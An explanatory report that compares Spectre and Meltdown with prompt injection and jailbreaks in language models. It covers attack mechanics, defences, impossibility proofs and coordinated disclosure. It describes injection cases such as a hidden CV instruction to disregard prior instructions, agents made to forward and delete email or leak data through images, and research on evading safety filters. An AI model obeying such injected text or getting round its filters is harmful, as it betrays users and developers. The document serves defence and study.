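# Responding to weaknesses that come from the design of AI systems: what the handling of Spectre and Meltdown shows

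## How speculative execution flaws and language model weaknesses work

Spectre and Meltdown are attacks on computer processors. Researchers discovered them in 2017 and published them in January 2018. Together, they affected chips from every major manufacturer. Each can let one program read another program's data, such as passwords, even when the attacked software has no bugs. Both depend on a feature that makes processors fast. Modern chips run instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and discard the results of any that are not.

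Prompt injection and jailbreaks are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text the model should only read, and the model follows them. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. These attacks also depend on a feature people want, since a language model is useful largely because it follows instructions written in ordinary language.

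Although speculative execution flaws and language model weaknesses have almost nothing in common technically, both come from what makes the products useful. The companies responsible therefore could not remove the cause without giving up much of what they were selling.

### Why processors guess

A processor can carry out instructions much faster than main memory can supply it with data. This matters most at a branch, a point where a program goes one of two ways depending on a value (for example, charging for delivery only if the order is small). If the value is still on its way from memory, the processor may have several hundred clock cycles to fill, according to *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Spectre.

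When a processor reaches a branch that depends on a value it doesn't have yet, it can guess which path to take instead of waiting. This is called speculative execution. The processor bases the guess on which way the same branch went before, saves a checkpoint of its registers (the small set of slots that hold the values it is working on) and carries on down the likelier path. When the missing value arrives, the processor keeps the work if the guess was right. Otherwise it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, having lost about as much time as if it had waited. Most guesses are right, so speculative execution saves a lot of time overall.

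Instructions that a processor runs and then discards are "transient", so researchers call Spectre, Meltdown and the many related attacks that followed "transient execution attacks".

Restoring the checkpoint undoes everything that a program is supposed to be able to see, so the program continues as if the wrong path had never run. But it does not undo changes to the internal state that the processor keeps only to run faster. Xiong and Szefer (2020), in *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks*, explain the leak in terms of the instruction set, the specification that tells programmers what each instruction does. Processors follow this specification correctly, but it does not describe the internal state, where the leak happens. Kocher and colleagues point out that designers had assumed wrong guesses could not affect security because the processor reverted them.

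The most important piece of internal state here is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. The processor can read data from the cache quickly, but it has to fetch anything else from main memory, which is slower. Any program can time its own reads, and programs on one machine often share a cache, so one program can work out something about what data another has recently used. This is a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a by-product of computing, in this case the time a read takes. By 2018, researchers had been using side channels since the late 1990s to extract cryptographic keys from the power that devices drew, the radiation they gave off and the noise they made.

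In an ordinary cache attack, the attacker learns only what the victim program leaks as it runs normally. Speculative execution also lets the attacker influence which memory the program accesses.

### How a discarded guess gives away a secret

*Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022), a doctoral thesis at MIT, describes four stages of a transient execution attack. The attacker mistrains the processor, the processor mispredicts, instructions that it later discards transmit a secret into a side channel, and the attacker receives the secret.

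The first published version of Spectre shows how these work together. Suppose that a program holds a list and looks up entries on request. The program is carefully written, so before each lookup it checks that the requested position is on the list. The attacker first mistrains the processor by making a run of valid requests. Each one passes the check, and the processor's record of that branch leads it to predict that the next request will pass too.

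Next the attacker asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, at a moment when the processor has to fetch the list's length from slow memory. The processor predicts that the check will pass because it always has before, so it goes ahead and reads whatever is stored at that position, which might be one byte of a password.

The program's next instruction uses the byte to choose where to look in a second table, so a different byte would have led to a different place. Looking there copies that part of the table into the cache, and this is the transmission. When the length arrives, the processor finds that it guessed wrong and discards the byte, but the copy stays in the cache.

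To recover the secret, the attacker times access to each memory location the program might have read. One loads faster than the rest, and its position gives the value of the byte. In practice the timings are noisy and need some decoding. The attacker then repeats the procedure for the next byte.

Even so faint a trace can carry an exact value. In *Meltdown*, the team behind that attack (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) describes a small demonstration that isolates the effect. They wrote a program that used the number 84 to select one page of a large array, and arranged for the processor to read that page and then discard the result. The program's official state showed no sign of the read. But when they timed a read from every page, only page 84 came back fast.

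Kocher and colleagues used the full procedure to read the entire memory of a victim program they had written for the test. They also wrote JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the browser process running it. Their attacks worked on several generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen chips and on Arm-based processors in popular phones. A second version of Spectre targets branches whose destination varies. The attacker trains the processor to expect the wrong destination, so the victim briefly runs a fragment of code that the attacker chose because it will leak data. The attacker can do this training from a separate program.

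In both versions, the victim's own code usually leaks the data, even though that code may have no faults. Xiong and Szefer conclude that nobody can detect the attack just by analysing what the victim's software is written to do, because the hardware actually executes something different.

Most of these attacks require the attacker to run code on the same physical machine, but Xiong and Szefer note that an attacker can work remotely by getting the victim's own code to do both the mistraining and the receiving. The need for local code may seriously restrict attacks on a locked-down server with a single owner, but it restricts them less in the cloud, where strangers rent shares of the same machine, and in a browser, which runs code from every site its user visits. Xiong and Szefer list six kinds of boundary that transient execution attacks had crossed by mid-2020. Attacks had crossed between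 applications, between an application and the operating system, from one virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent) into another, and from a virtual machine into the software that manages them all. They had also crossed the boundaries of sandboxes, such as the one in which a browser confines a web page, and of enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas designed to hold secrets.

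### What is different about Meltdown

Meltdown needs no mistraining and targets the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to everything on the machine. In 2018, operating systems normally kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space because this made switching between the program and the kernel quick. A hardware permission setting was supposed to stop programs from accessing that memory.

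Meltdown exploits out-of-order execution, a close relative of speculation in which a processor starts later instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if earlier ones haven't finished. On the affected chips, a program could request a byte of kernel memory that it had no right to read, and the processor would fetch the byte and let the next few instructions use it before acting on the violation. The processor then cancelled those instructions and raised an error, but the byte had already left a trace in the cache, and the attacker could recover it by timing memory accesses, as in Spectre. Lipp and colleagues measured rates from 3.2 to 503 kibibytes per second, depending on the machine. Since the kernel commonly maps the computer's physical memory, the stolen data could include that of other people using the same server.

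In Meltdown, the attacker's own code performs the forbidden read, and the same attack worked against every major operating system of the time. Spectre takes more effort because it has to be tailored to the victim's software, which must contain a fragment of code that leaks in the right way. But Spectre works even on a chip that enforces every permission promptly, because the victim's software reads only memory it is allowed to read, though at a moment when it shouldn't.

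Meltdown also affects fewer chips than Spectre. The Spectre paper described the flaw behind Meltdown as specific to Intel, but this was wrong. The original Meltdown paper, *Meltdown* (2018), reported success on Intel designs going back to at least 2010 and left open whether other makers' chips were vulnerable. By 2020, Lipp and colleagues could list most processors from Intel and VIA, all of IBM's Power processors and a number of Arm designs as vulnerable. AMD's processors were not on the list, although they also speculate and are affected by Spectre, so it was evidently possible to build a fast chip without Meltdown, while there was no comparable example of one without Spectre.

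Both teams looked to hardware to fix the underlying problem. Kocher and colleagues wrote that sound solutions would need changes to processor designs and instruction sets, so that chip designers and programmers would agree on what a processor may leak.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no separate compartments of this sort. It works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it predicts the next one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

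The sequence usually comes from several sources. It tends to open with the system prompt, in which the application's developer tells the model what it is for and how to behave. The user's request follows. The application may then add outside material, such as a web page, an email or search results, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all of this as reaching the model in a single continuous stream.

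Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt, the user's message or a retrieved document starts and stops, and they train models to give each part a different authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and the model should treat a retrieved document as information, never as instructions. But the markers are only more tokens in the stream. In a processor, hardware checks whether a program may read an address, and Meltdown was possible because that check came too late. A language model has no equivalent check, only a learned tendency to treat labelled text in certain ways, which holds most of the time.

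David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that a language model internally has no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same diagnosis. It says that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels", so anyone who can get at the data can try to give instructions.

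Telephone networks once had the same problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts that in the 1960s, AT&T's network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. Callers could get a free call by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box made that tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not fix the flaw until a new system in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have had no such redesign, and it is hard to see what one would look like, because people want the text they supply to change what the model does.

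Experiments partly explain why the labels hold so poorly. Earlier studies had moved instructions from one labelled role to another and found that the model's output often stayed the same. Either the model did not detect the role, or it detected the role but this did not affect the output. To find out which, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of models. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, regardless of its actual markers. Text that sounds like a user's request therefore produces internal activity similar to that produced by a real one.

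The team also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, and compared the outcomes with the confusion the classifiers had measured. The success rate was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is good evidence about how the models they examined work, but a different way of training could still make the markers count for more. The team thinks current defences mostly teach models to recognise attacks they have seen before.

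### Injection, direct and indirect

A prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows text as an instruction when it should treat the text as data. The term dates from 2022.

David C gives an example from recruitment. A company's system instructs a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate has added text that a recruiter opening the file would not see, telling the model to disregard its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the company's instruction and the candidate's in one sequence, and it may well follow the candidate's.

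This is an *indirect* injection, because the candidate had no access to the recruitment system and only wrote a document that the system would read. *Not what you've signed up for* described this form of the attack in February 2023, when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and other software. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. Schneier on Security mentions someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. The distinction matters mainly because the two attacks tend to harm different people. A direct injection usually works against the company that runs the application, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim of an indirect one is often the user, who only asked for help with a document.

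OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains why the indirect form has become the more pressing of the two. Early chatbots held a conversation with one person, but current products browse the web, read data in a user's other applications and help to buy things, so text from many strangers ends up in the conversation. OpenAI classes the attack as a kind of social engineering, like phishing. This seems right about the attacker's methods, but a model differs from an employee who falls for a phishing email. The employee still knows that the message arrived by email, while injected text can alter the model's judgement of where that text came from.

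Injected instructions can do more harm in agents, AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model selects, puts the result into the next prompt, and repeats. Every web page the agent opens or message it reads therefore becomes part of the text that determines its next action. In the recruitment example, an injected instruction produces a wrong score. In an assistant that manages someone's email, it could make the assistant forward private messages to the attacker and then delete the evidence. An agent that can run code might run the attacker's code.

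No developer has found a way to rule out prompt injection. At a London security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software security foundation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Jailbreaks and their older relative

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, and the two overlap. Some jailbreaks pass off the user's text as something with more authority, such as a system prompt, and Ye and colleagues count those as injections. Others involve no confusion about sources. The user is entitled to give the model instructions but gives one it should refuse, and the model complies.

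Vassilev and colleagues describe two general reasons why this happens. First, developers train a model both to follow its user's instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims can conflict, and an attacker can word a request so that the model follows it instead of refusing. Second, the model's training in refusal covers a narrower range of text than the model learns to understand, so it can understand some harmful requests that it has not learned to refuse.

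Attacks of this kind are older than chatbots. Image classifiers have long been vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs modified to make a machine learning model misinterpret them. Altered images have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made self-driving vehicles swerve towards oncoming traffic.

Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read data but not change it, whereas a prompt injection can also make a system take actions. This is the biggest difference between the attacks on processors and those on language models.

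| | Spectre and Meltdown | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Valued feature | The processor runs ahead of the program instead of waiting for memory | The model acts on requests in ordinary language |
| Boundary that fails | The isolation of programs from one another and of the kernel from programs | For injection, the line between instructions and data; for jailbreaks, the limits that the developer set on output |
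| What the attacker gains | Secrets from memory, such as passwords and keys | Control of the model's output, and of an agent's tools; private data; material the model should refuse to produce |
| Who can change the design | Processor makers, but only in new chips | Model developers, though none has yet built a model that reliably separates instructions from data |

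## Telling a design-level weakness from a bug

On 3 January 2018, as news of Spectre and Meltdown was spreading, Intel said that the attacks worked on devices that were "operating as designed" and that reports of a "bug" or a "flaw" were incorrect. TelecomTV's *Intel responds to security research findings* (2018) reproduces the statement. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, disagreed. Linux Magazine's *Linus Torvalds Rips Intel for Meltdown and Spectre Flaws* quotes his reply that somebody at Intel needed to "actually admit that they have issues instead of writing PR blurbs".

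Intel was largely right about Spectre and largely wrong about Meltdown, and the difference has practical consequences. A developer who finds a bug can patch it and close the report. A design-level weakness comes from a system working as its makers intended, so it will turn up again in some other form, and the developer needs a plan for living with it. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Does the attack use the feature as designed?
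- Does fixing one instance leave reworded or neighbouring ones open?
- Would removing the cause also remove what makes the product valuable?
- Does a rule exist that separates safe input from unsafe input in every case?

For a pure design-level weakness, the answers would be yes, yes, yes and no.

SQL injection is a useful comparison because websites suffered from it for years before most adopted a real fix. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types more SQL instead of a name can then run their own commands on the database. David C notes that one innocent field on a web page could let an attacker extract or modify an entire database.

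### Is the feature working as designed?

Asking whether a component worked as designed is not enough to identify a design-level weakness, because a vendor can too easily answer yes. In SQL injection, the database correctly runs the query it receives, and the fault lies with the website that mixed a stranger's text into the query. In Spectre, the processor predicts branches from their history, as its designers intended, and the attacker supplies a misleading history.

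Whether Meltdown was a design-level weakness or a bug depends on what counts as the design. Intel maintained in its analysis that the attacks did not mean a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification". The processors did meet their specification, but most engineers would call Meltdown a bug because the permission check that should have kept programs out of the kernel's memory acted too late.

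Prompt injection is also partly a design-level weakness and partly a bug. It exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which makes the model useful, but a model that obeys instructions in a web page is departing from its training.

### Does a fix hold?

Blocking certain words in a website's search box stops one version of a SQL injection but leaves others open. Parameterised queries work better. The programmer writes the query in advance with a gap for the user's input, and the program sends that input to the database separately. The database then treats the input as a value, whatever it contains, so an attacker can't get round the fix by rewording the input. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

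*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, mentions Foreshadow and microarchitectural data sampling, which are closely related to Meltdown and leaked data even from chips that resisted it. But by then, most recent Intel processors had protection against all of these attacks, either in the hardware or in microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can update.

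Spectre has lasted longer than Meltdown. In March 2018, Intel's chief executive announced redesigned chips with "protective walls" against Meltdown and the second version of Spectre, in a post that TechPowerUp (2018) reproduced. Intel left the first version of Spectre to be addressed in software.

The second version of Spectre has also been hard to fix. The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) reports an attack by two MIT researchers, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan. It exploits a brief gap between the processor cleaning its record of past branches and the kernel relying on that record. On an older AMD chip with every default defence against it switched on, their program read kernel memory at about five bytes per second. In five of ten attempts, the program found and read the file that holds the system's password hashes.

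Microsoft has had a similar experience with its assistant Copilot. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists EchoLeak among the prompt injection exploits that vendors have confirmed. EchoLeak extracted data from Copilot without the user clicking on anything. In 2026, Microsoft patched another chain of weaknesses called SearchLeak (CPO Magazine, *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*), and then one called CoSnitch (TechRadar, *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). Each patch may well have been sound, but none of them eliminated prompt injection as a class of weakness.

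Nobody can test every possible injection either. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a 50-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take about 10²⁵⁰ forms. They also think successful attacks rely on a fairly small number of strategies, which they sort into six classes. If they are right, defenders can prepare for kinds of attack instead of individual wordings, though an attacker may still invent a new kind.

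### Would removing the cause ruin the product?

Websites lost nothing of value when they adopted parameterised queries. Visitors can still type their names.

Intel also removed Meltdown from new chips without giving up out-of-order execution, which suggests that the fix required only a modest sacrifice. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) notes that any processor with out-of-order execution could be vulnerable to Meltdown, though AMD's were not. Intel built protections into new server chips and then into desktop processors that it announced in October 2018, as Loeb (2018) reported in *Intel's 9th Gen Processors Offer Protections Against Spectre & Meltdown*.

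Spectre is different because its cause is speculation itself, and no maker of fast chips has been willing to give that up.

Damianakis and Psounis trace both the power and the weakness of language models to "a single design choice", which is that any text in front of the model can influence what it does next. A developer could offer an assistant that never acted on anything in a document, but it would be useless to people who ask assistants to carry out the steps in an attached file or deal with whatever a colleague's email requests. The loss might be small for a narrower product, such as one that only sorts reviews into positive and negative.

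### Is there a rule that always works?

The rule against SQL injection is that a visitor's text never counts as a command, and the rule against Meltdown is that an ordinary program may never use the kernel's memory. Both rules are simple, and a machine can apply them without understanding the input.

Researchers have also written down a rule for Spectre, called relative security. Under this rule, a program is safe if it leaks nothing while the processor speculates that it wouldn't also leak when running its instructions in order. The hard part is enforcing this on all the world's software without slowing it down.

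*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) applies this definition to AI agents. It is the most direct scholarly link between Spectre and prompt injection. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't.

Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This is not a leak by Dongol's definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the injected instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no honest request would have produced the code.

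Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if it loses every tool an injection could use as soon as it first reads untrusted text, and never gets them back. The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and injections that each trigger a single action. It concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. Agents also differ from processors in where a barrier can go. A barrier against Spectre can go just before existing code that might leak, but an injection brings its own leaking action, so the barrier has to come before the agent reads the attacker's text.

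Few others have compared prompt injection with Spectre. *The Spectre of AI*, a blog post from the vendor of the Ulaa browser, does so explicitly, but researchers more often compare prompt injection to attacks in which data ends up running as code. For example, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likens it to memory corruption.

Many agents decide what to do next from what they have just read, rather than following a fixed plan. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed rule will work for these agents. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on this if it is true and not if an attacker made it up, but the email reads the same either way.

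Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one an attack. Any policy therefore gives the agent the same probability of acting in both. Raising that probability lets more attacks through, and lowering it blocks more legitimate requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such a pair need not always exist. For example, a company could require a digital signature on approvals, or the agent could ask the user. But each check covers only some of the claims an attacker might make, and asking the user about everything defeats the purpose of an agent.

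They also tested two injection detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A detector that reads only the email has no information about what the user has authorised, so a better detector of the same kind would not help much.

| | SQL injection | Meltdown | Spectre | Prompt injection |
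|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack use the feature as designed? | Yes for the database, no for the website | Only on a narrow reading of the specification | Yes | Mostly |
| Does a fix leave neighbours open? | Not with parameterised queries | It did at first | Yes | Yes |
| Would removing the cause remove the value? | No | No | Yes | Yes for general assistants |
| Does a rule exist for every case? | Yes | Yes | On paper, but costly to enforce | Only for some restricted agents |

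### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

The NCSC published David C's post because security professionals kept treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. The post begins with older attacks in which a system treats data as instructions. SQL injection is one. Another is the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has room for and the machine runs some of it as code. But underneath, those systems still handle instructions and data differently. A database engine, for example, carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Engineers can therefore enforce the difference, as they did with parameterised queries, and as some Arm processors do by tagging memory according to its purpose.

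A language model has no such built-in difference for engineers to enforce. David C infers that the usual defences are attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. They include detecting injections, training models to prioritise real instructions, and marking which text is data. These defences can make attacks harder. David C is most wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

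The last step is to put prompt injection in a different category. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should make attacks less likely and less harmful, and consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

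David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. Some caution is necessary, because engineers may be able to add a distinction between instructions and data even if models don't have one built in. A database also can't distinguish a visitor's text from the rest of a query once the two have been combined. Engineers solved this by sending the data separately from the query, which was possible because SQL has a strict grammar with a fixed place for values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and people often want the model to act on the contents of a document. This seems a stronger reason for pessimism than the fact that models predict tokens.

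### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that complete protection is impossible. Their theorems are a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises it, but they are little help in estimating how often attacks on a particular product will succeed.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) study the architecture itself by asking how well an ideal observer could tell trusted text from untrusted text from the model's internal representations alone. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. TV is 0 when the sets have the same distribution and 1 only when they never overlap, so any overlap makes some errors unavoidable.

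The vectors for trusted and untrusted text overlap at the model's input, since the word "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and there the proof assumes an overlap, which is the point a sceptic would question. Ye and colleagues' finding that models internally treat injected text as coming from whatever source it imitates is some evidence for the assumption, but only for the models they examined. Pant and colleagues also exclude designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to software outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several such ideas as directions for research.

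An older result concerns jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Training makes α small. But a prompt full of sentences typical of the bad component shifts weight back towards it, much as evidence shifts a belief. If β measures how strongly each sentence does this, then a prompt of

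(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad component, where ε is the margin allowed by "almost". Because α appears inside a logarithm, training has surprisingly little effect on the length of the prompt. With β at 5, the low end of the team's estimates, making the behaviour a million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They could not extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, as their fitted values predicted. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, so that α is zero. It also assumes that a model divides into such components, and it does not account for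 limits on prompt length or filters that a company might add.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters. Its main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a known amount of computing to solve. The paper constructs a model that finds a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt, solves it, and carries out the harmful request inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

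This proves that some possible model defeats every fast filter that lacks access to its internals. It doesn't show that any deployed model would, and Ball and colleagues grant that their model may behave in a "contrived" way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned up in practice before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took more than $60 million.

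They also prove a result about filters that check the model's answers, and it holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. The proof assumes that the harm in an answer is itself hidden behind a puzzle, so the result has little bearing on answers that any informed reader would recognise as dangerous.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is about wrappers that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. If a wrapper treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe ones unchanged, it can't make every output safe, because some prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe will pass through unchanged. The proof doesn't cover filters that switch abruptly from accepting prompts to refusing them, though these may make other mistakes.

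### Is prompt injection a vulnerability at all?

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan think it is too early to say how much of the prompt injection problem is inherent in language models. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker would refuse or ask the manager. They blame a model's failure to do the same partly on training choices that make models overconfident and eager to please, and partly on engineering that gives models no reflex to stop when something seems wrong. They also think that resistance to injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", and they don't know whether a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel can ever be immune.

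If they are right, part of the weakness fails the test of value, because few customers would miss an overconfident assistant. Developers should fix that part and not use the architecture as an excuse. But the same essay calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", which is too strong a claim given the uncertainty it expresses.

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025), the bug hunter Joseph Thacker estimates that around 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. For example, an assistant that summarises email might automatically display images from the web. An injected instruction can make it request an image from the attacker's server, with private text in the address. Thacker's fix is to stop loading such images without the user's approval, which closes the leak even if the model still follows injected instructions.

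*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the first step in a longer attack, so defenders can interrupt it at later steps.

In the remaining cases, Thacker accepts that the injection is a vulnerability in its own right, such as when a model reads security logs and decides which events should trigger an alert. An attacker who can write to the logs may be able to make the model ignore a real intrusion. No restriction on tools would help, because the harm comes from the model's judgement. A person could review every log entry, but that would defeat the purpose of using the model.

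Thacker and David C both want developers to restrict what a manipulated model can do, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Thacker's account is more useful for repairing a particular application. But the 95% figure is a practitioner's estimate, and it seems likely to fall as companies let models make more decisions that nobody reviews.

### When a report goes in the wrong category

Treating a whole class of weaknesses as a single bug creates false confidence. The team blocks the wording in the report, confirms that the attack no longer works and moves on, but the next attacker uses different words. David C worries that developers who expect a fix like the one for SQL injection will build models into most applications without planning for attacks that will continue. Something similar happened with SQL injection. Few database-backed websites had protected themselves against it by 2010,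 and it took a decade of breaches to change the usual practice.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a fixable bug as a limitation of the technology. Thacker complains that companies close reports as duplicates because each mentions prompt injection, even when they describe problems that need different fixes, such as one involving images and another involving outgoing email. In 2025, the security company Tenable reported in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that a file's name could carry an injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. Tenable says the vendor replied that this was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate it. The security firm TecnetOne describes a similar dispute, in which Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell because they did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability.

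Such refusals can be reasonable. One of Russell's reports involved revealing the system prompt, which does little harm if the prompt contains no secrets. But a vendor can know this only after checking what the injection gives access to.

SearchLeak would have been easy to misclassify as only a bug or only a design-level weakness. It combined three weaknesses, none very serious alone, and at least one was specific to language models. A developer who receives a report like this should record the excess access in one entry, which can be closed when the patch ships, and the model's susceptibility to injected instructions in another, which has to stay open.

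## Coordinating disclosure among the companies affected

A design-level weakness in one company's product often affects its competitors, because they build on the same design. Whoever finds it has to decide which companies to tell and how long those companies may keep it secret before users hear about it. The usual method is coordinated disclosure. The companies that can fix the weakness are told first, under a secrecy agreement called an embargo, and the public is told later, on an agreed date.

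Coordinated disclosure works well when one researcher reports a bug to one vendor. But Manion (2018) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* that disclosure among many vendors "remains unsolved". Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that had worked on such cases for about 30 years. The senators were asking about Spectre and Meltdown, which the technology industry had kept secret for seven months.

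### June 2017 to January 2018

Several groups of researchers discovered the flaws independently. One of the discoverers was Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security vulnerabilities. The researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017.

The first misunderstanding came almost at once and left Google's incident response team uninformed for 45 days. The researchers mentioned that they had not informed the rest of Google, but the chip makers assumed that Horn had told the right people there. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports this from a conference panel where staff from Google, Microsoft and the Linux company Red Hat described the response.

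Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes, so the deadline would have been the end of August. It extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies that were developing fixes, according to a letter that Intel (2018) sent to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

For the first five months, the chip makers mostly dealt with other companies one at a time and shared little with each other. The joint effort also left out web browsers until late October, when Microsoft told the others that it had built a working attack on browsers. In early November, the chip makers, the researchers and a few large vendors met in person, and a Google engineer explained Retpoline, a software defence that Google had developed, to Microsoft and the others. Matt Linton of Google told the panel that "up until then, we were all afraid to talk to one another". In its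 reply to Congress, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), Microsoft wrote that in complicated cases the affected companies need to talk to each other directly, through group calls, meetings and private mailing lists.

Red Hat officially learned of the flaws only at the end of November. Its representative on the panel, Christopher Robinson, said he had to be "very vocal" to get other Linux companies included, although their engineers helped write the fixes. The team behind FreeBSD, another free operating system, learned of the flaws in late December. On 8 January, Tetlow (2018) told FreeBSD's users in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* that their fixes would be late because the team had received late notice.

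Manion dates the first public signs of the vulnerabilities to November 2017. Linux developers work in public, so anyone could see them making large, urgent changes to how the kernel's memory was kept apart from programs. Willison (2018), in *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*, quotes an observer who thought the changes looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". An AMD engineer then posted a message to a Linux mailing list that "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities", according to the security consultant Jake Williams, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. Outside researchers began to work out the attack and share their findings on Twitter, and the companies published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

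Eric Doerr of Microsoft told the panel that thousands of people had been working on the problem, and he found it "shocking" that the secret had lasted so long. The leak did less damage than it might have because patches for most high-risk systems were ready or nearly ready.

### Who heard too late

CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, both learned about Spectre and Meltdown from the public announcement. Intel contacted US-CERT later the same day. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises seven companies' replies to the House committee, and none of them had told either body in advance.

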